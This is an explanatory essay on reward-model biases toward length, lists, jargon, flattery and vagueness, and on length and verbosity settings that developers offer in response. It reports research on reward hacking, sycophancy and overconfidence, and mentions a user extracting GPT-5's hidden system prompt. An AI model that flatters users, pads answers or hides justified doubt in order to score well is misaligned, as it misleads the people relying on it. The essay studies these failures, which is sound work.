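# Turning Reward-Model Biases into User Settings

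## How reward models come to favour long, flattering and vague answers

A reward model is a program that reads an answer to a question and returns a single number intended to estimate how good the answer is. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use reward models late in training, when the language model can write fluently but has not yet learned which answers people want. Reward models have known biases. They tend to score answers too highly when they are long, flattering, formatted as lists or more confident than the facts justify, and a language model trained to get high scores picks up the same habits. Developers now also let users adjust several of these habits, including the length of answers, their warmth and their use of lists. Such an option may address a bias, serve as an excuse for it or only hide it, depending partly on how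 the bias got into the score.

### From comparisons to a score

People find it easier to choose between two answers than to mark one on an absolute scale, so developers collect comparisons. A rater sees a prompt with two answers, A and B, and picks one. The reward model r learns from many such picks through a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

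If two answers have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 point raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a lead of 2 points raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that this amounts to logistic regression on reward differences. The formula uses only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt. Adding 100 to every score would not change the probabilities, so a high score alone does not show that an answer is good. The formula also leaves out raters' reasons, and a rater who picks A because it is right leaves the same record as one who picks A because it is friendly.

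The language model, which researchers call the policy at this stage, then trains against the score. It writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A penalty keeps the policy near its starting point, because the score is only trustworthy for text that resembles what the raters saw. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, give the standard objective:

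maximise: average r − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and β sets how strongly training penalises that movement. The ideal policy multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(r/β) and rescales the results. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses this formula to analyse the whole process. Any feature that raises the score therefore becomes more common, and the smaller β is, the more common it becomes. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular alternative, trains the policy on the pairs themselves without a separate reward model, but it relies on the same Bradley-Terry formula and has the same weakness.

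Wang and colleagues define reward misspecification as a learned score's failure to rank answers as the designers' real aim would. Reward hacking occurs when a policy exploits this mismatch, scoring higher with answers that serve the real aim less well. Both are cases of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

### How padding earns a score

Suppose raters compare 100 pairs of answers to factual questions. In each pair, one answer is correct and the other contains an error, and the raters always pick the correct one, regardless of length. But correct answers tend to come with an explanation, and in 70 of the pairs the correct answer is also the longer one.

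Suppose further that the reward model can detect the error in only half of the pairs, and that the longer answer is correct equally often in both halves. Where it detects the error, the error explains which answer was picked. In the other 50 pairs, length is the only difference it can detect, and the longer answer won 35 times and lost 15. The best fit gives the longer answer a bonus w such that sigmoid(w) = 0.7, so w is about 0.85. The reward model then scores a padded answer about 0.85 points above an equally correct plain one, and scores a padded answer with an undetected error above a short correct one by the same amount.

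Suppose a policy is trained on this score, starting from a model that writes padded and plain versions equally often. Although nobody in the example ever preferred padding, the trained policy pads 70% of its answers when β is 1, 84% when β is 0.5, and 97% when β is 0.25.

*Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this for DPO. In the paper's model, some features of an answer determine its quality and others do not. Raters respond only to the first kind, but the policy weighs all of them in a linear sum. While the learned score differences remain small, the weights θ settle where Σθ = (2/β)μ. Here μ is the average difference in features between chosen and rejected answers, and Σ measures how strongly those differences vary, individually and together. An irrelevant feature can gain weight because chosen answers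 have more of it on average, or because it varies with a feature that matters and is credited with part of that feature's effect. Its weight is zero only in special cases where the terms cancel.

μ and Σ describe the source of the data, not its quantity, so collecting more pairs from the same source does not help. *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a plain-language account of the work, describes a small neural network trained on data with an irrelevant but predictive feature, then tested on cases where that feature pointed the wrong way. The network was right about 25% of the time after 2,000 training pairs and still about 25% after 128,000. The researchers' language-model test used one small model and synthetic hotel recommendations, in which details such as lobby size tracked the right choice almost perfectly. The mechanism is well established, but these experiments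 give little idea of how large the effect is in a commercial system.

Biases can also come from the raters. Someone who enjoys agreement, or who shares the user's misconception, may pick the agreeable answer over the true one, and the reward model then learns that preference. To measure how often this bias appears in the scores, Shapira and colleagues took questions in which the user voices a mistaken belief, generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with public reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, the endorsing answers had the higher average score. The researchers then had a language model write several answers per prompt and kept only the one with the highest score. As the number of candidates grew, the share of endorsing answers rose on the prompts where such answers had scored higher on average and fell on the others, so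 selecting for this reward increases flattery only on an identifiable subset of prompts.

### Testing one feature at a time

Ordinary data cannot show how much a reward model favours length itself, because longer answers often contain more. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025), a paper at the ICLR 2026 conference, therefore uses pairs of answers built to differ mainly in one feature. It studies five features: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy (in its tests, agreeing with the user and validating their view) and vagueness (making many general claims instead of a few specific ones). For example, a specific answer about the benefits of exercise names the loss of visceral fat and its effect on diabetes risk, while a vague one says that exercise "helps with weight, improves body composition, supports health".

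To make each pair, OpenAI's language model GPT-4o rewrote an answer to amplify the feature, then rewrote the result to remove the feature. The researchers compared the two rewrites with each other rather than with the original, so that any side effect of machine rewriting would affect both. They used 100 queries per feature. Those for length, lists and jargon came from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots. The sycophancy queries were generated to contain an opinion, and the vagueness queries concerned research on language processing, where answers should be specific.

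Four open reward models, all trained on the same public collection of comparisons, Skywork, scored the pairs. Three commercial language models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) judged the same pairs directly, as developers often use such models in place of human raters. Each pair also received three human judgements, and the majority decided.

Bharadwaj and colleagues report two quantities:

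- *Skew* is the share of pairs in which the model favours the version with more of the feature.
- *Miscalibration* is the share of pairs in which the model's choice conflicts with the human majority.

A good reward model has a miscalibration of zero, meaning its skew matches the human one. The human skew need not be zero, since people may have good reason to want more of a feature.

On average across the features, reward models and people disagreed in 39.4% of cases. Answers with more of a feature tended to score higher with the reward model (a correlation of +0.36) but to appeal slightly less to people (−0.12). These averages hide large differences between features, as do the results of the repair the researchers later tried.

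| Feature | Reward models favour the version with more of it | People favour it | Change in conflicts after repair, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists | 89.5% | about as often | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Sycophancy | a little less often than people | about 50% | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
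| Vagueness | about 61% | far less often | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |

The reward models' preferences on lists were close to people's, with conflicts in only about 13% of pairs. Conflicts were most common for jargon and vagueness, occurring in more than half of pairs. For jargon, that is no better than chance, because models and people would have conflicted about 49% of the time if each had chosen at their own usual rate without regard to the particular pair.

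Sycophancy is an unusual case. The reward models favoured the agreeing version about as often as people did, but often in different pairs, and they conflicted with people in 40.6% of pairs overall. The three language-model judges favoured the agreeing version much more often, in roughly 75 to 85% of pairs, which matters wherever developers use such judges to supply the comparisons.

The Skywork data partly explains these preferences. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one answer had list structure, raters chose it 65.5% of the time. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) uses the same data and also starts from surface cues that predict the chosen answer there. The imbalance for jargon was far smaller, at 54.4%, which seems too weak to account on its own for such a large departure from human taste.

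The margins of error on these numbers are wide because each feature had only 100 pairs. Three of the study's authors judged the vagueness pairs, because the questions needed expertise, and they knew what the study was testing. The instruction for the length pairs was to make the answer longer and change nothing else, so the result applies to padding and does not show that readers dislike long answers with more content. Some of the link between length and reward is legitimate, since *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) points out that longer answers are often more informative.

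### What the added pairs repaired

To reduce these biases, Bharadwaj and colleagues trained the reward models further on altered Skywork pairs. They chose pairs in which neither answer showed a given feature, had GPT-4o add the feature to the rejected answer, and kept that answer ranked below the preferred one. With 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature, average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between model and human skew fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Results on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed.

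Nearly all of the gain in agreement with people came from jargon and vagueness. For length, the skew fell by about 15 points, but conflicts with human judgement barely fell. Conflicts rose slightly for lists and sycophancy, though the intervals in the table are too wide to exclude no change. The researchers attribute these two increases to overcorrection, because the reward models had not favoured either feature more than people did, and the new pairs pushed their preference below the human level.

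*Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better* explains why this kind of repair overshoots. If answers with the feature always lose, training has no natural stopping point, and the weight on the feature can fall past zero and turn negative. The paper proposes adding pairs of equally good answers that differ in the feature, with the winner picked at random. These pairs push the weight towards zero and no further. The reason, which Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) state precisely in *Selective Tie Learning*, is that a tie between two answers the model already scores equally does not push the weight either way. Zero is the right target for a feature with no bearing on quality, but not for lists, which people in the experiment plainly wanted.

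Newer reward models also overcorrect outside the laboratory exercise. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics, comparing each wrong answer with a short correct one and a wordy correct one. An older model favoured the wordy answers. Several recent ones, whose makers had curated the data against wordiness, penalised them, sometimes scoring a concise wrong answer above a long correct one. The bias towards agreeing with users was more persistent. On questions that the reward models could otherwise get right, a user's wrong suggestion led them to score the wrong answer highest in 24 to 63% of cases. Fein and colleagues could reduce the length bias by removing a single direction from the model's internal activations, but they found no similarly simple way to remove harmful agreement without also weakening helpful agreement.

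### Vague and unsure are different things

Vagueness is different from hedging, though the two are easy to confuse. "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the treaty dates from 1848" is hedged. The doubt may or may not be justified, but the claim is specific enough that a reader can look it up and find it wrong. "Many political and economic factors shaped the treaty" is vague. It expresses no doubt, yet it can hardly be wrong because it commits the writer to almost nothing.

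Reward models score vague answers too highly, as Bharadwaj and colleagues found, but they penalise hedging. In tests by Fein and colleagues, putting an expression of doubt in front of a correct answer reduced by an average of 22.6% how often reward models ranked it above a wrong one. When both answers were wrong, every model ranked the one without the doubt higher. Training on such scores can therefore push a policy to sound certain while saying little that anyone could check. A control that makes a chatbot admit doubt more often would not make its answers less vague, and a demand for more specific answers could worsen its tendency to sound certain.

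### Settings, tastes and faults

A setting is a control that lets a user or developer change a feature of the model's answers without retraining the model. Changing a setting does not alter the reward model or anything the policy learned from it. The default is what the model does when nobody changes the setting.

The case for settings begins with the fact that people prefer different answers. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied two datasets in which several raters had judged every pair of answers. Raters diverged on 39% of the pairs in one and 24% in the other, excluding ties and slight preferences. In the samples of disagreements that the researchers read, length played a part in 38 to 44% and format in 20 to 32%, while errors in the answers accounted for far fewer than half. Reward models trained in the usual way favoured one answer about as decisively when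 raters disagreed as when they agreed.

Even a reward model that captured the split in users' preferences exactly would serve the minority badly. If 60% of users prefer the longer of two answers and 40% the shorter, the Bradley-Terry formula scores the longer one 0.41 points higher. A policy that starts out writing both equally often, trained on that score with β at 0.25, will write the longer one 84% of the time. Because the same score applies to everybody, the 40% who prefer the shorter answer will get it only 16% of the time. A length setting lets them choose it.

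That argument holds for a matter of taste, by which I mean nothing more than a feature whose best amount differs between well-informed users.

Length, lists and technical level are largely matters of preference. A specialist and a schoolchild, for example, can both be right about how much jargon they want. A fault, by contrast, makes the answer worse for any well-informed user. Padding, vagueness where the question calls for specifics, and agreement with a false belief are all faults. Economists similarly distinguish product features that buyers rank differently, such as a paint's colour, from those that all buyers rank alike, such as whether it peels.

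The same feature can include both matters of taste and faults. A warm tone is a matter of taste, while praise for bad work is a fault, and a reward model that favours agreeableness gives both higher scores. Agreement with human raters does not settle whether something is a matter of taste or a fault. Miscalibration is measured against the majority of raters, and with flattery the majority may be the source of the problem, as OpenAI's experience with an overly flattering version of GPT-4o in 2025 suggests. The term "well-informed" matters in both definitions because someone who enjoys hearing that a business plan is brilliant would usually enjoy the praise less on learning that the plan is not.

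A faulty reward can also enter training through a style control. ChatGPT once offered a "Nerdy" personality, and a reward signal in its training scored answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures above otherwise similar answers, according to Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us*. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that the personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all goblin mentions, so a third of the mentions were in answers to people who had not chosen it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes how the company retired the personality, removed the reward signal and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5, which was already in training by the time OpenAI found the cause, still mentioned the creatures more often than its predecessor, even though it never had the Nerdy option.

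Three questions therefore apply to any setting that corresponds to a known bias. One is whether the setting hides the misspecification. A user who switches to short answers no longer sees the padding and stops complaining about it, but the reward model still rewards padding and everyone on the default setting still reads it.

Another question is whether offering a setting legitimises the reward model's misspecification by presenting a fault as the user's choice. This is hardly a problem for matters of taste, but unearned praise misleads users who choose it just as it would if it came by default.

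The last question is whether the setting makes the misspecification measurable. If most people who change the length setting turn it down, the gap between the default and their choice gives a rough estimate of how much the reward overvalues length for them. A developer can also hold length fixed and check whether the score still rises with answer quality. However, users' choices are good evidence only where they can judge what they are choosing, so many people turning flattery up would not show that it is good for them.

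## Answer length as a setting

Data collected to stop models from mistaking length for quality can also be used to make length adjustable. A choice between two answers doesn't record the rater's reasons, so Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) had raters score possible reasons separately in *HelpSteer*, an NVIDIA project. Raters from a pool of about 200 scored each answer from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, without comparing it to other answers. The finished dataset contains 37,120 scored answers.

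### From ratings to a dial

Raters judged verbosity relative to the question, so two answers of equal length can get different marks. A bare "yes" to a yes-or-no question is succinct, while a "yes" followed by a restatement of the question and an explanation is verbose. A 0 means the answer contains only what the prompt asked for, a 2 means its length is about average for such a prompt, and a 4 means it is particularly long or wordy. Under the guidelines, raters give a very long answer a 4 whether its length comes from repetition, which is a fault, or from rich detail, which some users want. Repetition should also lower the mark for coherence.

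NVIDIA collected the marks for SteerLM, a training method that Yi Dong and colleagues introduced in 2023 as an alternative to RLHF. As Wang and colleagues describe it, SteerLM has four steps:

1. Train a model to predict the marks that human raters would give an answer.
2. Use that model to mark a large collection of existing conversations.
3. Fine-tune a language model on those conversations with the marks attached, so that it learns what an answer with a verbosity of 1 or 4 looks like.
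4. Have the fine-tuned model write new answers, mark them, and train on the good ones. The HelpSteer team left this step out because it added little.

After this training, a request can include the marks that the answer should earn. Raising the requested verbosity increased the average answer from 422 to 1,125 characters, or from roughly 70 words to 190. Control over complexity was much weaker. Raising the requested complexity moved the answers' reading level only from US school grade 8.5 to 9.1.

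SteerLM treats all the attributes it scores alike, so in principle a user could also request an incorrect or incoherent answer. NVIDIA's demonstration let users adjust only verbosity and complexity, which are matters of taste. Helpfulness, correctness and coherence, where a low score is a fault, were normally set to the maximum.

The default for verbosity was also 4, the maximum, so anyone who left the setting alone got the wordiest style the model had learned. On MT Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions that GPT-4 grades, its answers averaged 1,193 characters, compared with 604 for a model trained on the same conversations without the marks. The longer answers scored higher, 7.54 out of 10 against 6.29, though length was probably not the only reason. Twelve volunteers who ranked answers without knowing their source preferred the SteerLM model to Meta's Llama 2 Chat in 57.5% of comparisons,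 even though Llama's answers were longer.

### The same mark as a penalty

RLHF needs a single score for each answer, so a reward model that predicts five marks has to combine them. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, did this in two ways. They had collected a new dataset of 10,681 prompts with two answers each, and at least three raters marked every answer. When they tested their 70-billion-parameter reward model on RewardBench, the general test mentioned earlier, they used this sum:

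test score = 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence + 0.55 × complexity − 0.4 × verbosity

This reward model gives verbosity a weight of −0.4, so an answer that is two points more verbose than another loses 0.8 points, the same as it would lose for being one point less correct. A larger reward model from the same project had a similar weight, −0.33. The researchers searched for the weights that gave the best results on RewardBench, so −0.4 does not measure how much users dislike wordiness. Longer answers also often use more complex language, which has a positive weight, and those answers would regain part of what they lose for verbosity.

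For training language models, the researchers used a shorter sum:

training score = 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence

Verbosity now has no weight. Length could still raise the reward indirectly if raters scored wordy answers as more helpful, but they hardly did in this dataset, where the correlation between verbosity and helpfulness was 0.06, down from 0.26 in the first HelpSteer. In one example from the guidelines, a plain "No" gets 4 for helpfulness, while a full sentence with the same meaning gets 3.

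Answer length also barely changed, averaging 1,514 characters before training on this score and 1,497 after only 64 steps of reinforcement learning. A second method, which repeatedly generated answers and applied DPO to the best and worst, ended at 1,492. These results suggest that a developer can keep length out of the reward without penalising long answers, provided raters' helpfulness marks are not already biased towards them.

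Wang and colleagues used verbosity as a dial as well, in a new version of SteerLM. Its ideal policy follows from Bayes' rule:

P(answer | prompt, requested marks) ∝ P(requested marks | prompt, answer) × P(answer | prompt)

The last term is the probability that an ordinary model would write the answer. The term before it is the probability that the answer would earn the requested marks. Suppose an ordinary model writes a short and a long answer equally often. The short one has a 60% chance of getting a 1 for verbosity and a 5% chance of getting a 3, and the chances are reversed for the long one. If the user requests a 3, the ideal policy writes the long answer 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.05) = 92% of the time. If the user requests a 1, it writes the short answer 92% of the time.

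This differs from RLHF, where the multiplier e^(r/β) grows with the score. If the score includes a bonus for length, a longer answer always gets a larger bonus. With a requested mark, the multiplier is largest for answers that match the request, so an answer can be too long as well as too short.

However, a given verbosity setting does not correspond to a fixed length. Answers in HelpSteer2 were three times as long on average as those in the first dataset, yet the average verbosity score rose only from 1.53 to 2.00. The prompts had changed too, and raters judge length by what the prompt calls for. NVIDIA found that requesting a 2 for both verbosity and complexity now gave better answers than requesting a 4, so it lowered both defaults.

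Even after the researchers had clarified the guidelines and removed inconsistent marks, raters also agreed less about verbosity (0.55) than about helpfulness (0.79). On this scale, 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The lower agreement on verbosity may be partly because a prompt often gives little indication of how much its writer wants to read.

### Word limits that reverse a preference

*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), by researchers at Meta and New York University, starts from the ambiguity about how long an answer should be. Someone who asks about the tennis player Coco Gauff might want a few sentences or several pages. The right length is clearer if the rater knows whether the person is listening to a voice assistant, looking at a phone or working on a laptop, but a rater who sees only the question has to guess. Methods that penalise length during training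 still assume that each prompt has one best length, so they don't remove the need to guess. The researchers propose stating a length limit in the prompt and judging the answer against it.

They first tested how well existing models followed such limits. They took 802 prompts from AlpacaEval, a public collection of everyday requests, and set a word limit for each. The limit was the length of the shortest of the answers that GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large had given to the original prompt, so at least one strong model had already answered within it. The April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo exceeded the limit on 49.3% of prompts and Claude 3 Opus on 37.0%, while the much smaller Llama 3 8B Instruct exceeded it on only 7.0%. The instruction did shorten GPT-4 Turbo's answers, from an average of 277 words to 187, but often not by enough.

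To train models to obey, the researchers developed Length-Instruction Fine-Tuning, or LIFT, which turns ordinary comparisons into comparisons with a limit. Suppose a rater preferred an answer of 180 words to one of 90:

1. The pair stays in the data, because the lengths differ by at least 10 words.
2. One new copy of the prompt begins with the instruction to use 190 words or less, which is the longer answer's length plus 10. Both answers fit, so the rater's preference stands.
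3. Another copy gets a random limit between 90 and 180 words, say 120. The 180-word answer breaks it, so the 90-word answer becomes the preferred one.

If the rater had preferred the 90-word answer from the start, it would win in both copies.

The original data had 3,200 pairs. The researchers dropped 223 whose answers were too similar in length. In the remaining pairs, the preferred answer was longer in 1,894 and shorter in 1,083. The researchers made two copies of each, which gave 5,954 new pairs, and by the rule above the preference flips in 1,894 of these. (The paper gives 1,083 as the number of flipped pairs, but that is the number in which the preferred answer was already shorter.) They then trained models with DPO on the original and new pairs together.

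The table compares this with ordinary DPO on the original pairs alone. Its last two columns come from a separate test with no length limit in the prompts.

| Starting model | Over the limit, ordinary DPO | Over the limit, LIFT | Average words with no limit, ordinary DPO | Average words with no limit, LIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 65.8% | 7.1% | 211 | 220 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 15.1% | 2.7% | 218 | 242 |
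| Llama 3 8B | 58.1% | 6.1% | 188 | 158 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 7.1% | 3.1% | 308 | 285 |

LIFT made all four models much better at keeping to a length limit. The researchers also tested Llama 2 70B with limits far tighter than most of those in training. When they cut each limit to a tenth, the model trained with ordinary DPO broke nearly all of them, while the LIFT model broke fewer than 10%. A model trained with a version of DPO that penalises length wrote shorter answers in general but could not adjust them to a particular limit. At the stronger penalty setting, it exceeded the normal limits on 45.0% of prompts.

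The researchers also had GPT-4 compare each answer with the short answer whose length had set the limit, and counted any answer over the limit as a loss. With Llama 2 70B, LIFT raised the win rate from 4.6% to 13.6%. Most of that gain came from more answers keeping to the limit. Among those that did, the win rate works out at about 13% with ordinary DPO and 15% with LIFT, so the training did little to improve the answers in other respects.

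LIFT also leaves much of the original preference for length in place. In the copies where both answers fit the limit, the longer one is still preferred 64% of the time, the same rate as in the original data. The training data also includes the original pairs unchanged, with no limit. It is therefore unsurprising that answers to prompts without a limit became longer for two of the models and shorter for the other two. LIFT usually keeps answers within a limit the user sets, such as 120 words, but it doesn't ensure a more suitable length than before when the user sets none.

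### Letting the question decide

A reward model can also adjust its preference for length to the question, which would help people who give no instructions about length. Bu, Huo and colleagues (*Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, 2025) argue that earlier corrections for length bias made reward models less accurate by suppressing length equally for every question. A request for an explanation may need a long answer, but someone who asks what makes garlic spicy probably wants a direct one.

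Their reward model calculates three numbers. A quality score q is meant to be independent of length, a length score l rises with the length of the answer, and a weight w depends only on the prompt. The total is:

r = q + w × l

Suppose a long answer has a quality score (q) of 1.0 and a length score (l) of 2.0, while a short answer has 1.4 and 0.5. If the prompt's weight on the length score is 0.5, the long answer wins by 2.0 to 1.65. If the weight is 0.1, the short answer wins by 1.45 to 1.2. During training, one penalty discourages any correlation between q and the number of tokens (words and pieces of words) in the answer, and another term encourages correlation between l and the number of tokens.

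Bu and colleagues compared this with a standard reward model and two uniform corrections. One correction balances the training data, and the other, Odin, separates length from quality and then ignores length. They trained the reward models on a public collection of comparisons between answers to questions, then used each reward model to train a language model.

| Reward model | Agrees with the human choice | Errors on "length-neutral" pairs | Errors on "length-sensitive" pairs | Change in answer length after training |
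|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62.2% | 64.2% | 19.5% | +32% |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | 37.2% | 44.3% | −37% |
| Odin | 57.9% | 39.1% | 45.1% | +4% |
| Adjusted to the question | 63.2% | 46.6% | 30.5% | +15% |

The uniform corrections reduced errors in one group of pairs but increased them in the other, with slightly more errors overall. The adjusted reward model agreed with people about as often as the standard one, but its scores were much less strongly linked to length. GPT-4o also compared answers from language models trained on these rewards with answers from one trained on the standard reward. It preferred the adjusted version in 37% of cases and the standard version in 28%, and called the rest ties. Odin's version did slightly worse than the standard one, and the balanced-data version did clearly worse.

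The two error columns need some caution because the researchers grouped pairs by comparing the lengths of the preferred and rejected answers, so the labels do not independently identify questions that call for a long answer. A separate test gives better evidence that the weight responds to the subject. It used questions from forums on academia, cooking, baking and law, where human ratings depend on length to different degrees. The adjusted model's reliance on length followed the human pattern across the forums more closely than the standard model's or Odin's did.

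An adjustment of this kind can provide a better default length for a question, but it cannot account for differences between the people asking it, such as one who is preparing a lecture and another who is cooking. A user setting can, so a developer could use one alongside Bu and colleagues' method.

Anthropic tried a simpler version of the same idea with Claude 3 in 2024. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* notes that Anthropic used the system prompt to tell the model to answer very simple questions concisely and complex or open-ended ones thoroughly. This changes the default for everyone without retraining the model, but it depends on how well the model judges what a question needs.

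### OpenAI's verbosity parameter

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (August 2025) announced a general length control for a commercial model, a parameter called verbosity that can be set to low, medium (the default) or high. Developers set it in the API, through which their software sends requests to the model. Explicit instructions take priority, so a request for a five-paragraph essay should produce five paragraphs at every level, although the paragraphs may be longer or shorter.

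In its developer guide, OpenAI describes the verbosity parameter as a hint. It influences how much detail the model includes but guarantees nothing about the answer's length. OpenAI also offers a separate token cap, which guarantees a maximum length but can cut an answer off mid-sentence.

To show the effect, OpenAI asked GPT-5 why the sky is blue. At low verbosity, the answer was one paragraph that explained the scattering of light, why the sky does not look violet and why sunsets are red. At high verbosity, the answer added haze, polarised light, the sky on Mars and the black sky of a planet without air. Some readers would enjoy these additions and others would skip them. The number of lists also grew, from none at low verbosity to one short list at medium and several under separate headings at high. A user who wants more detail may therefore get more lists, although these are separate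 preferences.

The control can also change the output itself, as well as how fully the model explains it. OpenAI asked GPT-5 mini, a smaller version, for a program that sorts a million random numbers. The responses used 575, 943 and 2,381 tokens at the three levels. The low version was a plain script, while the high version let the user choose between two sorting methods and set several other options. For a poem about a boy and his dog, the counts were 560, 849 and 1,288.

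OpenAI concludes from such examples that the parameter changes length while preserving "correctness and reasoning quality". One poem and one easy program, each written once per level, are not enough to show this. A poem has no correct answer, and a model that can sort numbers at every level may still make more mistakes on harder questions at one level than at another. A better test would use many factual questions at each level and count errors and omissions separately, since a short answer about a medicine could contain no false statements and still leave out a warning the reader needed.

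OpenAI has not explained in these documents how the parameter works inside the model, but users have found a plausible mechanism. In *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) published text that another user, Tommy Hughes, had extracted from the model. The text sets a default "oververbosity" of 3, on a scale from 1 (the minimum needed to satisfy the request) to 10 (as much detail as possible), and any other request about length overrides it. Willison could not confirm the text but thought it was probably accurate.

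In *Verbosity Low not working with Reasoning None + GPT 5.1 API*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user complains that the low verbosity setting has no effect on GPT-5.1 when reasoning is switched off. A respondent disputes this and says the hidden values are 1 for low, 2 for medium and 5 for high. Neither account is confirmed. If the values are right, the parameter works much like a requested mark in SteerLM, because both put a number in the prompt that the model has learned to associate with a style of answer.

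### When nobody changes the setting

Developers set the verbosity parameter, so a person using an app built on GPT-5 gets the level its developer chose, or medium if the developer chose none. Users can still ask for a shorter answer, but they have to remember to do so each time or find a place to save the preference. For users who do neither, whether the length suits them depends on how well OpenAI chose the medium level and on what the model learned from its reward.

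Readers' choices would be a better check on the default than developers' choices, because readers do not pay for each token. For GPT-5.5, a later model, OpenAI kept medium as the default but advised that low is often a better starting point for concise answers. If most developers then switched to low, that would not show that readers found medium too long. OpenAI charges by the token and notes that lower verbosity also returns answers faster, so a developer may choose low to save money and time even if the app's users would prefer more detail.

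The parameter is more useful for testing the reward model directly. A developer could generate answers to the same questions at all three levels, have people judge whether the extra text is worth reading, and compare the reward model's scores. If scores rise from the medium level to the high level even where people find the extra text not worth reading, the reward model is overvaluing length. Separate marks for correctness and coherence, like those in HelpSteer, would help show whether either improved along with the score.

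Correcting the default means changing how long the model's answers are when the user doesn't request a length. OpenAI appears to have done this for ChatGPT in 2026 with GPT-5.5 Instant. According to Tech Jack Solutions, a technology site, OpenAI said it had trained the new default model to use fewer words and reported a reduction of about 30% from its predecessor. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT-5.5 Instant is now the default* also found shorter answers in a trial of seven prompts, though some of the prompts asked for brevity. Unlike a new setting, the change reached users who had never looked for a way to adjust length. It is unclear from the reported reduction whether the model dropped padding or useful detail, or whether OpenAI changed the reward model to achieve it.

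OpenAI's models for developers still tend to give long answers. *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI's guide to a later family of models, warns that GPT-6 Astra tends to give detailed, formatted answers with lists and tables. The guide supplies an instruction that developers can add to ask for concise paragraphs, with lists only for material that needs them. If a developer does not add it, the app's users will get the model's usual style unless they ask for something else.

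## What else changes when length is penalised

A developer who wants shorter answers by default can subtract points for length during training. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports an experiment in which this shortened the answers but also made the model more confident and less accurate. Unlike length, which is largely a matter of taste, unjustified confidence is a fault, so even people who wanted shorter answers may end up worse off.

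### The length-penalty experiment

The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta, on prompts from a public collection called UltraFeedback. They used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning in which the policy writes several answers to each prompt and training favours those that score above the group's average. The score came from one of the Skywork reward models, less a charge for length:

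training score = reward model's score − λ × (tokens / 100)

When λ is 8, a 200-token answer loses 16 points and a 150-token answer loses 12. The researchers ran the training four times each with λ at 0, 4 and 8, using different random seeds.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of an answer | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence, from 0 to 1 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
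| How well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Correct answers on TriviaQA | 56% | 41% |

The third measure is the chance that the model states more confidence in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 would mean that its stated confidence does not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. TriviaQA contains factual questions that the model answers in its own words. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, did not change, so a developer who checked only that exam would have concluded that shortening the answers did no harm. The researchers also found no significant change in how often the model switched its answer to suit the user.

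Training without the penalty did not change confidence or TriviaQA accuracy, so the penalty caused the shift, not reinforcement learning itself. Accuracy fell almost four times as much as stated confidence rose. The model would have become more overconfident even if its stated confidence had stayed the same.

Confidence plausibly rises because a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" takes up tokens, so omitting it reduces the length penalty. Omitting it also raises the reward model's score, since Fein and colleagues measured a 27-percentage-point penalty on doubt for this model.

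The loss of accuracy is harder to explain. Shorter answers may leave the model less room to work something out, which would matter more for open questions than for multiple-choice ones, but the experiment does not separate this from the effect of dropping doubts. The penalty may also have overcorrected for the length bias, since the researchers chose the values of λ themselves and did not estimate how much the reward model overvalued length. In the mathematics tests by Fein and colleagues, this reward model already tended to undervalue wordy answers. It ranked a concise correct answer above a wrong one 75% of the time, but a wordy correct answer only 68%. The experiment used one small policy and one reward model, so it shows that the side effect can happen, but not how common it is.

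### An example with two features

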